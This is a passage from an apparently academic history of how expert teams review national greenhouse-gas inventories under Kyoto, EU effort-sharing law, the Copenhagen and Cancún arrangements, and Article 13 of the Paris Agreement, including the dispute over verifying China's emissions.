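The market kept such cases from becoming disputes. At the end of 2014 the Netherlands also held 84 million units from emission-cutting projects, so if its emissions figure had been slightly higher, it would have handed in more units and still met its target.

Pulles proposed that review teams should stop pursuing any issue that would change a total by less than half, or a third, of its uncertainty range, as long as the country had a sound system for compiling its inventory. For a country with an uncertainty of 3 per cent, a third of the range is 1 per cent. Reviewers of Germany's inventory could then have passed over a fault of 9 million tonnes a year, worth about €90 million at a hypothetical price of €10 a unit. Pulles wanted to reduce the reviewers' workload because he expected the Paris Agreement to quadruple the number of inventories and double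 the work, even with reviews only every two years.

### Experts as diplomats

*The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015) raised a different objection, about the behaviour of the review teams. Anna Huggins, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, argued that Kyoto's designers had tried to take politics out of enforcing the treaty. Independent experts would apply agreed rules, and the Compliance Committee would deal with the consequences. The committee's facilitative branch would advise and help countries that were struggling.

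In Huggins's account, governments and reviewers bypassed the facilitative branch during the first target period, and the expert teams took over persuading countries to comply. The teams did this case by case, through improvised diplomacy, and Huggins doubted that small groups of technical specialists would do it reliably or treat all countries alike. She wanted to confine them to technical and procedural tasks and leave persuasion to the facilitative branch, which had to follow rules of due process. She also thought future climate agreements would probably rely on expert teams with no Compliance Committee above them, and argued that those teams would then need procedural safeguards of their own.

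Her objection bears on the idea of the power as a threat. When a team listed a problem and the country sent a new estimate, the matter ended without going to the enforcement branch, and nobody ruled on whether the team had been right to insist. Huggins notes that by early 2015 the branch had decided eight substantive matters of any kind, while the teams had completed well over 200 reviews. The more often the threat worked, the more decisions were made in correspondence between a few experts and a ministry.

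This criticism can be answered only in part. The Kyoto rules required teams to explain a suspected fault and advise the country on how to fix it, so some persuasion was part of the job. A committee of lawyers and diplomats could hardly have advised on emission factors for cattle within the six weeks a country had to respond. Pulles found that secretariat staff spent about twice as long finalising a review report as preparing for the review, partly on checks meant to keep the treatment of countries comparable and fair. Experts had to pass examinations before joining a team, and lead reviewers met regularly to compare practice. These measures made it more likely that two teams would handle the same fault in the same way, but they did little for a government that gave in to a mistaken team to avoid a public dispute.

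### The second target period

In 2012, governments agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020. These bound fewer large emitters, because Canada had left the Protocol and Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new target. Governments had not yet agreed on how to review the new figures, and in November 2015 the UNFCCC reported that the annual reviews due that year had not begun because the guidance for them was still under negotiation. Almost three years into the target period, review teams still could not use their treaty power to adjust emissions figures.

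Governments finished the rules a few weeks later, at the Paris conference of 30 November to 13 December 2015. The UNFCCC record of that meeting contains two decisions that carried the Kyoto system forward, one on accounting and reporting and the other on review and adjustments. The first kept the limits beyond which a country with a faulty inventory lost its right to trade. So the Kyoto Parties renewed the power to replace a country's figure at the same conference that produced the Paris Agreement. Whatever they thought of the power in general, they did not regard it as unworkable for countries that still had Kyoto targets.

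The renewed system started slowly. A country's assigned amount could not become final until a team had reviewed its initial report, and most of those reviews took place between August and October 2016. According to the UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories and other information reported by Parties* (2020), the secretariat published Slovakia's review in March 2017, the European Union's in May 2018 and Kazakhstan's in February 2019. The EU therefore had no reviewed limit until more than five years into an eight-year period.

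In 2020, 42 countries submitted inventories, but the secretariat organised individual reviews for only 24 because neither its core budget nor voluntary contributions covered the rest. If no team reviewed a submission, nobody could list a problem in it that year, let alone calculate an adjustment.

The secretariat still trained experts to apply adjustments, in one of its courses for Kyoto reviewers. In 2020, 30 people passed at least one examination in these courses. When the secretariat published these numbers that December, the amendment containing the second round of targets was not yet in force. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period those targets covered.

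Each target period ended with a "true-up", extra time for obtaining missing units. IISD's *Secretariat Releases Kyoto Protocol CP1 Final Compliance Reports* dates the first true-up from 10 August to 18 November 2015, and expert teams checked the results in one week the following February. Pulles cites a study that found every Party except Ukraine had met its commitment. Ukraine had emitted less than half its assigned amount, so excessive emissions cannot have caused its failure.

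For the second period, countries had to submit their final reports before 24 October 2023, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the review of the report upon expiration* (2024), which covers Slovakia. There was no third period. Article 5.2 of the Protocol still provides for adjustments, but no country has a current assigned amount against which reviewers could count an adjusted figure.

### The European Union's technical corrections

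The European Union gave itself a similar power over its own members. EU law sets each member state a yearly limit on emissions from transport, buildings, farming, waste and other sectors outside the main EU carbon market. Until 2020 the limits came from the 2009 Effort Sharing Decision. If a state exceeded its limit, the next year's limit fell by 1.08 times the excess. As under Kyoto, an understated inventory could therefore save a government money.

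Article 19 of Regulation 525/2013 required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to review the inventories before it judged compliance. Experts working with the European Environment Agency began each yearly review with general checks on every state. They examined a state's inventory more closely if the state asked or if the checks found a significant issue, such as an ignored recommendation from an earlier EU or UN review, or an over- or underestimate of an important source. If they then found that an estimate broke the agreed guidelines, they could calculate a "technical correction" in consultation with the state. At longer intervals, the Commission ordered a comprehensive review that examined every inventory in full.

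A 2014 regulation on how to carry out the reviews set the minimum size for a correction at 0.05 per cent of the state's total emissions without forestry, or 500,000 tonnes, whichever was smaller. For the Netherlands, which emitted about 200 million tonnes a year, the threshold was about 100,000 tonnes. The 500,000-tonne limit matters only for a country that emits more than a billion tonnes a year, and no EU member now does. Pulles's proposal would have let UN reviewers ignore faults at least 20 times as large.

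The Commission takes the final decision and sets each state's emissions for the year in a legal act. A state can comment on a proposed correction and submit a better estimate, much as under Kyoto, but there is no elected committee to hear its objection. It can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Unlike Kyoto's one-sided adjustments, the corrections can also work in a state's favour, because they can be made for overestimates as well as underestimates.

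For emissions from 2021 onwards, the same system continues under Article 38 of Regulation 2018/1999. Lawmakers later added a comprehensive review for 2025, and its results feed into the national limits for 2026 to 2030. Those limits are calculated starting from each state's average emissions in 2021, 2022 and 2023. A state that overstated its emissions in those years would get looser limits for the rest of the decade, so states have the same incentive to overstate that Kyoto's base year created.

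The combined effect of the corrections is as hard to calculate as that of Kyoto's adjustments, because the Commission's yearly decisions list only a final total for each state. The corrections themselves are in separate review reports on each country.

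## 2007–2012: the dispute over checking developing countries' emissions

In 2007, as review teams began work on the first Kyoto reports, governments opened talks on what should follow the Protocol's first target period. Much of the argument about checking emissions concerned large emitters such as China, India and Brazil, which had no targets or review teams under the Protocol.

Governments could not just extend the Kyoto correction to these countries, because an adjustment hurt only a country that needed tradable units to meet a target. If reviewers had added 50 million tonnes to China's total, China would have owed no units because it had no target. The argument therefore turned to the more basic question of whether foreign experts could examine a developing country's figures at all.

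### What governments agreed at Bali

At Bali in December 2007, the Parties gave themselves two years to reach an outcome. Their mandate, the UNFCCC's *Bali Action Plan* (2007), twice uses the phrase "measurable, reportable and verifiable", soon shortened to MRV. For developed countries, the phrase comes directly before "commitments or actions", so its meaning is fairly plain. For developing countries, it comes at the end of a long clause about "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", meaning steps to limit emissions that each country chose for itself. These actions would be "supported and enabled by" technology, money and training, "in a measurable, reportable and verifiable manner".

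The closing words are ambiguous. If they apply to the actions, developing countries had agreed to let others check what they did, but if they apply to the support, rich countries had agreed to prove that they paid. They might also apply only to actions supported by foreign money, which would leave out any action a country paid for on its own.

In *Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement*, a paper for the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, an American policy institute, Breidenich and Bodansky (2009) took the words "measurable, reportable and verifiable" to cover both developing countries' actions and the support they received. A negotiating document (UNFCCC 2009) also applied the words to both. This reading left open whether a wind farm that China built with Chinese money needed a foreign check.

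"Verifiable" was vague too, because it didn't specify who would do the verifying. Breidenich and Bodansky define verification as an independent check on the accuracy and reliability of reported information, and note that a country's own agencies or auditors can carry it out. A 1995 agreement on high-seas fishing, for example, requires each state to set up its own procedures for verifying what its vessels do. A government could therefore accept the word "verifiable" at Bali and still expect to do the verifying at home.

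Both sides could find precedents, depending on whether they compared emissions cuts to other environmental commitments or to arms control. Breidenich and Bodansky note that most environmental treaties have no regular check on the data that states report. Even under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which they call unusually successful, verification happens only if someone brings a complaint. By that standard, the expert reviews that rich countries already underwent were an exception, which developing countries were being asked to join. In arms control, however, where states have strong reasons to cheat, governments generally regard strict verification as essential, often with on-site inspections.

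### Copenhagen, December 2009

The two years ended at the Copenhagen conference. Hillary Clinton, the US Secretary of State, arrived on 17 December 2009, a day before the conference was due to end. At a press conference, she offered to help raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries if all major economies took meaningful action and provided "full transparency" about it (Clinton 2009, *Remarks at the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). A reporter asked whether the United States would walk away if China refused. Clinton answered that she could hardly imagine such a financial commitment without transparency from China. The next reporter asked what standards China would have to meet. She said that the lack of even a commitment to pursue transparency was "kind of a dealbreaker for us".

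Clinton insisted on the principle but said that many approaches would be acceptable, as long as no country ruled the subject out. In her view, China had already accepted the principle that year, including in a joint statement by Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao in Beijing, and was now backing away from it. She did not ask for reviewers to have the power to change China's figures, which the United States had never accepted for its own figures because it had no Kyoto target.

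He Yafei, China's vice foreign minister, replied the same day that international scrutiny should not extend to efforts a country paid for itself, according to *U.S. Cash Promise May Propel Climate Talks Forward* (Miller, 2009), a report for the American broadcaster PBS. China was not afraid of being monitored, he said, but "it is a matter of principle".

The next day China's premier, Wen Jiabao, defended his country's target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of national income by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. Wen (2009), in *Build Consensus and Strengthen Cooperation*, called the target voluntary and unconditional, and said it would be mandatory inside China, under the supervision of law and public opinion. He promised better statistics, more transparency and "international exchanges, dialogue and cooperation", but not verification.

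Afterwards China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, was blunter. In his ministry's *Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi On Premier Wen Jiabao's Participation*, he listed international verification of China's voluntary target among others' "unreasonable demands", along with the attempt to link that target to finance for poorer countries. The link was awkward for China, because its refusal could cost Bangladesh or Ethiopia money. Yang complained that rich countries were pressing the large emerging economies while trying to win over poor nations and small islands.

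China coordinated with India, Brazil and South Africa, a group known as BASIC. According to the ministry's account, Wen met their leaders several times and urged solidarity. Miller reported that India, like China, was holding out for deeper cuts by rich countries. Inspection worried Beijing more than it worried governments that emitted little and needed money. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, backed the $100 billion figure, which was less than many developing countries wanted, in return for more reliable funding and a say in managing it. The African group's spokesman, Kamel Djemouai of Algeria, said that no deal was better than a bad one.

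Accounts of the final hours conflict. Dialogue Earth's *When China said no* cites Western press reports that Wen refused to join Obama at a leaders' meeting because the Americans insisted on verification, and sent a vice-minister instead. Mark Lynas, a British journalist in the Maldives delegation, wrote that China had wrecked the talks. In Yang's version, Wen rescued them through shuttle diplomacy. Neither is a neutral witness, since Lynas belonged to a delegation and Yang was defending his premier. Both accounts agree with the official speeches that verification was among the main obstacles.

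### Fairness, trust and the fear of obligations

China's first argument was about fairness. Wen said that developed countries had produced 80 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions since the Industrial Revolution. China's income per person had only just passed $3,000 a year, 150 million of its people lived below the UN poverty line, and many of the countries with Kyoto targets had let their emissions rise. This is a strong argument for developed countries to cut first, but a weaker one against outside checks on China's figures, because a poor country can have light obligations and still publish numbers that outsiders check.

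China's better argument was that checks are hard to separate from obligations. UN-REDD (2009), the UN programme on emissions from forests, said in its summary of the conference that international measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) would make the actions a developing country took without international support more formal. A government can quietly revise a voluntary goal, but once foreign experts report on it every two years, missing it becomes a public failure, and other governments will soon treat the goal as a promise.

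China's target also made verification more intrusive than it would have been for a Kyoto country, because it limited emissions per unit of national income rather than total emissions. Suppose that emissions and income both stood at 100 in 2005 and income tripled to 300 by 2020. A 45 per cent cut in emissions per unit of income would then allow emissions of 165. If officials overstated income as 330, the same cut would appear to allow 181.5. A verifier would therefore have to examine China's economic statistics as well as its coal data. This also supports the American side of the dispute, because a country with such a target could misreport both its income and its emissions.

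Breidenich and Bodansky argued for checks on the grounds that credible measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) would give governments more confidence in one another and so make a stronger collective effort possible. Competition is another reason for checks, since a government that makes its steelmakers pay for their emissions will want evidence that rivals abroad face something similar. Clinton tied her demand to China's size, as the largest emitter and nearly the second-largest economy. A world emissions total also means little unless the biggest emitters calculate their shares by comparable methods.

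The American position also had weaknesses. The US target, a cut of about 17 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020, still depended on legislation that Congress had not passed. Much of what the United States wanted to check was also harder to verify than an inventory. Breidenich and Bodansky give the example of a fuel-efficiency standard. Experts can confirm that a country adopted it and that emissions from cars fell, but they cannot know for certain how much of the fall the standard caused.

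The World Trade Organization offered a model for scrutinising large countries without assigning blame. Its members reviewed one another's trade policies at intervals that depended on each country's share of world trade: every two years for the four largest traders, every four years for the next sixteen and every six years for the rest. A similar rule for emissions would have put China and the United States under the same regime because both were large emitters. Climate negotiators instead kept the 1992 climate convention's two lists, which separated developed from developing countries.

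### Consultations instead of verification

The compromise appears in paragraph 5 of the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009). Fewer than 30 governments and European bodies, including the United States and the BASIC countries, had worked on the text. Developed countries would have their cuts and their finance measured, reported and verified under existing and future guidelines. For developing countries the treatment depended on who paid:

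- If foreign money supported an action, the action would undergo international MRV.
- If a country paid for the action itself, the country would verify it at home and report the result every two years. Those reports would then go through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines to "ensure that national sovereignty is respected".

He Yafei's principle went into the text almost unchanged. The United States got regular reports followed by an international step, though the text did not call that step "verification". The text also included the promise of $100 billion a year, "in the context of" meaningful action and transparency. Least developed countries and small island states could act voluntarily.

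The division by source of money suits individual projects, although the Accord gives no rule for projects with mixed funding. It does not suit inventories, because a national total covers every power station and herd in the country, and nobody can separate the emissions that foreign donors paid to reduce from the rest. The Accord put inventories in the two-yearly reports, so in practice they received the gentler treatment.

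The conference "took note" of the Accord without adopting it, and countries that supported it could sign up later. Advocate (2010), a publication of the University of Georgia's law school, called the Accord a political document rather than a legal one.

### Two tracks

A year later, at Cancún, the Parties formally adopted the outline, and at Durban in 2011 they adopted guidelines for it. Developed countries would undergo international assessment and review, and developing countries would undergo international consultation and analysis. The comparison below draws on the guide by van Asselt and colleagues and on the rules for expert teams that governments added in 2013.

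| | Assessment and review | Consultation and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Annex I Parties | Non-Annex I Parties; least developed countries and small island states only if they choose |
| Report every two years | Emissions, progress towards a national target, projections, support given | Emissions, actions and their effects, needs, support received |
| Experts | Expert review teams | Teams of technical experts, most of them from non-Annex I Parties |
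| Experts' output | Review report | Summary report, which the team finalises in consultation with the country |
| Stage among governments | Written questions, then a session on each country | A workshop with questions and answers |
| Possible follow-up | The Convention's implementation body can send conclusions to the full conference | The same body notes the summary report |
| Can experts replace a figure? | No | No |

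The last row applies to both columns. Experts on the developed countries' track could ask for information and give advice, and the separate yearly reviews of those countries' inventories continued. But only Kyoto allowed corrections that counted towards a target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no target for Kyoto's second period, so review teams could comment on their figures for emissions from 2013 onwards but could no longer adjust them. Developing countries began a mild form of review at about the same time.

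### "Non-intrusive, non-punitive"

The Copenhagen Accord's only safeguard for developing countries was respect for their sovereignty. At Cancún the Parties expanded it, agreeing that the process would be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty". They repeated these words in the Durban guidelines and again in 2013, and a version later went into the Paris Agreement.

The idea of gentle review predated the dispute with China and had first protected rich countries. In 2012 Switzerland reminded other governments that the Parties' first conference, in 1995, had ordered reviews of developed countries' reports in a "facilitative, non-confrontational, open and transparent manner". Switzerland meant to reassure developing countries that they were being offered much the same terms as rich countries had accepted. The precedent could also serve as a warning, because ten years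 after the 1995 decision the Kyoto Parties adopted detailed rules that let expert teams recommend replacement figures for most of the same countries.

"Non-punitive" ruled out penalties such as the loss of trading rights. The Cancún decision also barred any discussion of whether a country's policies were appropriate, so an expert could remark that an inventory left out methane from landfills but could not suggest that the government build fewer coal plants. The meaning of "non-intrusive" was less clear. The formula did not forbid experts to notice errors, but governments that accepted it disagreed about whether experts could visit a country, ask others for data or write a report that the country disliked.

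### Twelve answers on the expert teams

These disagreements became public in early 2012, when governments answered the Durban conference's invitation to comment on who should analyse developing countries' reports and how. The UNFCCC's *Views of Parties on the composition, modalities and procedures of the team* (2012) contains twelve submissions, none of them from India.

In a text of less than a page, China wrote that the process was "neither a review nor a compliance process" and should remain distinct from the one for developed countries. Experts would examine developing countries in groups, check that each report was complete, compare its methods with the guidelines and write a summary in close consultation with the governments concerned.

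Saudi Arabia wanted each team to include someone from the region of what it called "the investigated Party", to respect sovereignty. Brazil proposed that the Consultative Group of Experts, a UN panel that helps developing countries prepare their reports, should do the analysis itself. The experts would be assessing the kind of work they had advised on. They would share their draft with the country, incorporate its comments and finish the text with the country.

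The United States proposed a more thorough process under the same formula. Experts would determine whether the information in a report had "a solid foundation", assess it against the country's commitments under the Convention and seek information from international organisations and other outsiders. They could visit a country if it invited them. If the team and the government disagreed, the government's comments would go into a separate section and the experts' findings would remain unchanged. Switzerland wanted the experts alone to be responsible for the summary. The European Union proposed requiring a country to give the experts, within six weeks, the information needed to back up its report.

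The least developed countries were an exception. Gambia, writing for the group, argued that any review of developing countries' reports had to be "objective, credible and recognized by Parties", and described the existing reviews of rich countries as the goal. The group had a practical reason for this, since a country with a trustworthy inventory could hope to sell emission reductions on international markets. Gambia also wanted experts to be able to judge whether donors had delivered the money they promised. But the group insisted that review be voluntary for its own members.

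Developed and developing countries both worried about capacity. Brazil and Gambia asked rich countries for money. Japan warned that experienced reviewers were already scarce and overworked. It suggested that the size of a team could depend on a country's emissions, and Norway made a similar suggestion. New Zealand raised the option of permanent reviewers on the secretariat's staff, which would have ended the reliance on borrowed government experts. The United States was less concerned, pointing to more than 1,050 names on the UN's list of experts.

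None of the twelve submissions contains a proposal for a power to replace a country's figures, even those from governments that had been subject to Kyoto's adjustments. The dispute was over how closely experts could examine developing countries' emissions and who would have the final say on the content of the experts' report.

Governments settled the dispute at Warsaw in November 2013, in a decision listed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014). The draft that went to the conference, the UNFCCC's *Composition, modalities and procedures of the team of technical experts* (2013), was closer to the Chinese and Brazilian positions than to the American one. Each team would work in a single place, with no provision for country visits. The team would identify which of the required items a report contained, analyse the information, and work out with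 the country what help it needed to report better.

Under the Warsaw rules, the country "may" supply further information, but the experts could do nothing if it did not. A Kyoto team that got no answer had to presume that the estimate was faulty. The Warsaw teams also had to "respond to and incorporate" the country's comments, and the country had three months to make them, compared with four weeks under Kyoto. Brazil's panel did not become the examining body, but each team was to include at least one of its members where possible, and they could make up a third of the team.

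These terms were mild enough for the largest developing countries to take part. According to van Asselt and colleagues, 40 developing countries, about a quarter of all non-Annex I Parties, had been through the workshop stage by mid-2019. The 40 included China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and 13 of them had been through it twice. By then, foreign experts had analysed China's reports on actions it had largely paid for itself, and other governments had questioned it about them.

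## 2012–2015: the review clause of the Paris Agreement

Governments began work on a treaty for all countries while they were still arguing over how gently to treat developing countries' reports. At Durban in December 2011 they set a 2015 deadline for finishing it. Bodansky (2021) points out in *Paris Agreement*, a legal introduction written for the United Nations, that the Durban mandate settled little. It mentioned neither the lists of 1992 nor "common but differentiated responsibilities", and required only that the result be "applicable to all Parties". The result could be "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force".

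That openness mattered for inventories because nobody in 2012 knew whether the new treaty would have binding limits against which to count corrected emissions figures.

### Why the targets lost their legal force

The Kyoto Protocol had not kept all its signatories. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound developed countries without new commitments for developing countries in the same period. The United States signed the Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

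Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but by 2011 its emissions were far above that level. The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that buying enough units to comply would cost about C$14 billion. Canada gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the target period ended, so it never had to match its emissions with units. Canada's withdrawal shows a limit on what reviewers could achieve, because for a country already over its target, every tonne they added to its inventory raised the cost of staying in a treaty that it could leave at a year's notice.

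Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but took no target for 2013 to 2020. Japan argued that a treaty with no limits for the United States or China covered too little of the world's emissions. According to Bodansky, relatively few countries were willing to accept further Kyoto targets, and the search for a broader agreement moved elsewhere.

In 2013 the United States argued that each country should set its own target. It also rejected a common base year, which would have made the targets easier to compare. The European Union wanted binding targets in the treaty, much as under Kyoto. Many developing countries wanted a combination of the two models. Brazil, speaking for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for developed countries' targets to be "defined top down" through negotiation, while Ethiopia wanted a bottom-up approach for its own targets.

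New Zealand proposed the combination that eventually prevailed, in which every country would choose its own target and follow common, mandatory rules on reporting and review. At Warsaw in November 2013, governments began to write of "contributions" instead of "commitments", which left open whether the targets would be binding. By the time the Paris conference opened, more than 180 states had announced what they intended to do without knowing how it would be checked.

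The Paris Agreement requires each country to prepare a nationally determined contribution (NDC), its own climate target or plan, every five years, to explain and account for it, and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it. It does not require the country to achieve it. A country that promises to cut emissions from 100 units to 60 by 2030 but only reaches 70 has not broken the treaty if it has passed the measures, filed its reports and submitted its next target. In Bodansky's account, transparency takes the place of legal force, because other governments and the public can see the shortfall and object.

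South Africa and AILAC, an alliance of Latin American countries that included Colombia, Chile and Peru, warned that transparency was "no substitute for legal force". Brazil made the same complaint about accountability, and the European Union wanted a compliance system as well as transparency. Once the targets were voluntary, the reporting rules were the main part of the agreement that could still be made mandatory, so governments fought harder over their wording.

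### What governments wanted from review

Delegates stated most of their positions aloud, and reporters summarized each in a line or two, so the table shows what each side chose to stress, which may be less than its full policy. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 February 2015* (2015) covers a session in Geneva, where governments were assembling the negotiating text, and *Geneva Highlights, Thursday, 12 February 2015* (2015) covers another two days later. *Transparency is what states make of it* (van Deursen and Gupta, 2024) also uses statements of this kind, from 36 rounds of talks, to study what governments had asked for on adaptation and finance.

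| Government or group | What it wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Self-chosen targets without a common base year; one system of reporting and review for all | Delegates' statements |
| European Union | A legally binding treaty; one system for all; a compliance system that went "beyond transparency" | Bodansky on the binding treaty; delegates' statements |
| Small island states | A legally binding treaty; common base years, methods and accounting rules; ratification of Kyoto's second round of targets | Bodansky; *Geneva Highlights, Thursday, 12 February 2015*; delegates' statements |
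| Like-Minded Developing Countries, including China and India | No extra burden on developing countries from reporting on adaptation; ratification of Kyoto's second round | van Deursen and Gupta; *Geneva Highlights, Thursday, 12 February 2015* |
| African Group | A test of whether developed countries' targets were adequate; reports on what adaptation would cost, set against the money pledged | Delegates' statements; van Deursen and Gupta on adaptation |
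| Arab Group, through Saudi Arabia | No compliance section in the text yet, because it prejudged the treaty's legal form | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
| AILAC | Legal force as well as transparency; light duties for developing countries; ratification of Kyoto's second round | *Geneva Highlights, Thursday, 12 February 2015*; delegates' statements |

Developed countries were united in wanting one set of rules for everyone, which would hold China and the other large emerging economies to something stricter than the consultations agreed at Cancún. Most developing countries wanted to keep separate systems for developed and developing countries. Some of their negotiators suspected that accepting common reporting would soon lead to common responsibility for cutting emissions. China had had a similar worry at Copenhagen.

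Developing countries opposed weaker review of rich countries. The least developed countries warned against "lowering the standards" of the checks and compliance rules that applied to developed countries, and others asked for a guarantee of "no backsliding". The calls in Geneva to ratify Kyoto's second round of targets were consistent with this position, since those targets came with the power to correct inventories.

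The European Union, South Africa and AILAC all wanted a bad review to lead to something firmer than publicity, so positions on consequences did not follow the divide between rich and poor countries. Saudi Arabia objected to the compliance section on procedural grounds, but if it had succeeded, the treaty would have lost its only provision for acting on a bad review. Sovereignty, which had dominated the debate at Copenhagen, hardly came up in these exchanges. The Cancún formula of non-intrusive, non-punitive review already protected developing countries, and negotiators now had to decide whether to extend it to all countries.

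### The power to correct in the drafts of 2015

If any government tried to carry Kyoto's adjustments into the new treaty, the attempt should appear in the negotiating texts. Those texts were long lists of alternatives in square brackets, mostly without the names of the governments that proposed them.

In June 2015 negotiators in Bonn merged some of the options on transparency, and the results appear in the UNFCCC's *Working document* (2015). Paragraph 141, on the purposes of the transparency system, offers a choice between a framework "differentiated" between developed and developing countries and a single or common one. Both options list accountability and a "robust verification system" among their aims. One variant would have ensured that commitments were "complied with and verified".

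Paragraph 143, on principles, comes closest to preserving the power to correct inventories. One item would have based the new system on "the existing transparency framework under the Convention and its Kyoto Protocol". The Kyoto framework included adjustments, so a government could later have cited those words in their favour. But the phrase is very general, and neither paragraph proposes that reviewers should go on replacing figures.

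The reference to Kyoto was gone by December. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement builds on "the transparency arrangements under the Convention", and its fourth paragraph lists them: national communications, the two-yearly reports, and the two review tracks from Cancún. Experts could not change a country's numbers under any of these arrangements. The words "accountability" and "verification" do not appear in Article 13 either.

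"Adjustment" also appears elsewhere in the 2015 papers, where it refers to governments changing their own targets or figures. In February, India asked for "adjustments" based on historic responsibility during a discussion of countries' targets, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The UNFCCC's *Draft Decision on workstreams 1 and 2* (2015), dated 6 November, included several options in its passages on targets and accounting. One would have let a developing country adjust its target after an extreme natural event or if finance failed to arrive. Another would have required an "equivalent adjustment" by both sides when one country transferred emission reductions to another. A third would have let countries make "technical corrections" to their baselines, the forecasts against which some countries measure their cuts.

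This evidence does not identify any government that asked to keep inventory adjustments, or a date on which such a request disappeared, but it is too thin to show that nobody asked. A request could have been in paragraph 145, one of the "mega-paragraphs" of the transparency section. The June document does not reproduce that paragraph, and governments refused to merge several of its options.

The drafts also don't reliably show who opposed what. According to a footnote in the UNFCCC draft of 5 December, proposals to leave a provision out "do not figure in this text". The French presidency of the conference then took over the drafting. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister, consulted the negotiating groups and issued a series of texts, each with fewer open points, until the conference adopted the last one by acclamation on 12 December. An option could be dropped between versions without a vote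 or a recorded objection.

### What Article 13 lets reviewers do

The first paragraph of Article 13, in the UNFCCC report on the Paris conference, says the transparency framework is meant to "build mutual trust and confidence" and "to promote effective implementation". It does not mention establishing whether a country has complied. The framework covers "action and support", so it applies to the money that rich countries provide as well as to emissions.

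The second paragraph of Article 13 grants flexibility to "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". A country must be developing and also lack capacity, which on paper excludes a wealthy state with a good statistics office. The wording does not settle who judges the need. Because the framework "shall provide" flexibility, a country that qualifies has a right to it. Paragraph 89 of decision 1/CP.21, the conference decision that accompanies the treaty, allows flexibility in the scope, frequency and detail of reporting, and in the scope of review. Under the same paragraph, visits by reviewers "could" be optional for these countries. Developed countries have no such option, which implies that a visit is not in itself too intrusive.

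Under the third paragraph, reviewers must work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty", and avoid placing an undue burden on countries. This gave Germany and Japan the protection that developing countries had won at Cancún. The effect is easiest to see in the earlier invented example of a cement industry, where a government reports 4 million tonnes and the experts think 5 million is closer.

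"Facilitative" allows the experts to explain to the ministry how they arrived at 5 million. "Non-punitive" rules out most of what made a Kyoto adjustment punitive, such as the margin added for caution and the loss of trading rights. "Respectful of national sovereignty" is the most obvious obstacle to writing 5 million into an official account over the government's objection, but it is weaker than it looks because Kyoto adjustments had changed only the compliance accounts. A lawyer could therefore have argued that publishing a second figure beside the government's own left the government's figure unchanged. "Non-intrusive" is the vaguest of the four, and might rule out a demand for confidential data from a single cement works.

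These words govern how reviewers conduct the review but do not list what they are forbidden to do. Reviewers have no instruction to correct inventories. Both treaties require countries to use methods accepted by the IPCC. Article 5.2 of the Kyoto Protocol also requires adjustments when a country does not use them, but Article 13.7 of the Paris Agreement does not.

Under paragraph 11, information on inventories, on progress towards targets and on support provided "shall undergo" a technical expert review, so neither China nor Canada can refuse one. Reports on adaptation, and on the support that developing countries need and receive, do not have to be reviewed. For developing countries that need it, the review must also include help in identifying what they lack. Every country must then take part in the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which other governments ask it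 questions.

However, a country can be reviewed only if it submits a report. Paragraph 90 of the decision adopting the Agreement requires countries to report at least every two years, except the least developed countries and small island states, which may report at their discretion.

Paragraph 12 lists the reviewers' tasks:

- They give "consideration" to the country's support for others and to how far it has implemented and achieved its target. Kyoto's Article 8 had called for a "thorough and comprehensive technical assessment", a noun that invites a verdict.
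- They "identify areas of improvement", which is the best hook for an expert who thinks an emission factor is wrong.
- They review whether the information is consistent with the agreed guidelines, and allow for any flexibility the country has used.

The experts can therefore conclude that the cement figure departs from the guidelines and that the government should correct it. The list does not include calculating a replacement figure, and nothing in the paragraph gives such a calculation any effect. After 2015, governments could still have interpreted the list a little more broadly, because paragraph 13 left the detailed procedures to later talks, which ended at Katowice in 2018.

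Under paragraph 98 of decision 1/CP.21, the new rules would "build upon and eventually supersede" the arrangements that governments had agreed at Cancún and Durban, once countries had filed their last reports under them. The paragraph cites those arrangements by decision and paragraph number, and Kyoto's review and adjustment rules are not among them. The decision could hardly have replaced the Kyoto rules, because it came from the Parties to the 1992 Convention, including the United States, and only the Parties to the Protocol could repeal a Kyoto power. At the same conference, the Protocol's Parties renewed the power to correct inventories for the targets that ran to 2020. Decision 1/CP.21 did not end that power, which ran out with the last Kyoto target period.

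### A committee without an enforcement branch

Under Kyoto, the enforcement branch of the Compliance Committee could impose an adjustment to a country's emissions inventory that the country had rejected. Article 15 of the Paris Agreement sets up a mechanism "to facilitate implementation of and promote compliance" with the agreement. Its committee must be "expert-based and facilitative" and work in a "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

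"Non-adversarial" means that Paris has no opposing sides, and so no dispute over a number to decide. "Non-punitive" repeats the limit on reviewers. "Expert-based" still leaves room for technical judgement, and UNFCCC decision 1/CP.21 opens the committee's 12 seats to people with scientific, technical, socioeconomic or legal competence. Each of the UN's five regional groups fills two seats, and small island states and least developed countries fill one each.

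Neither Article 13, which covers the reviews, nor Article 15, which covers the committee, links the two, so any procedure for sending a reviewer's finding to the committee had to come from later rules. In the negotiations, Bodansky writes, some countries wanted a "help desk" for governments in difficulty, while others wanted a more independent body to police compliance.

### Four explanations

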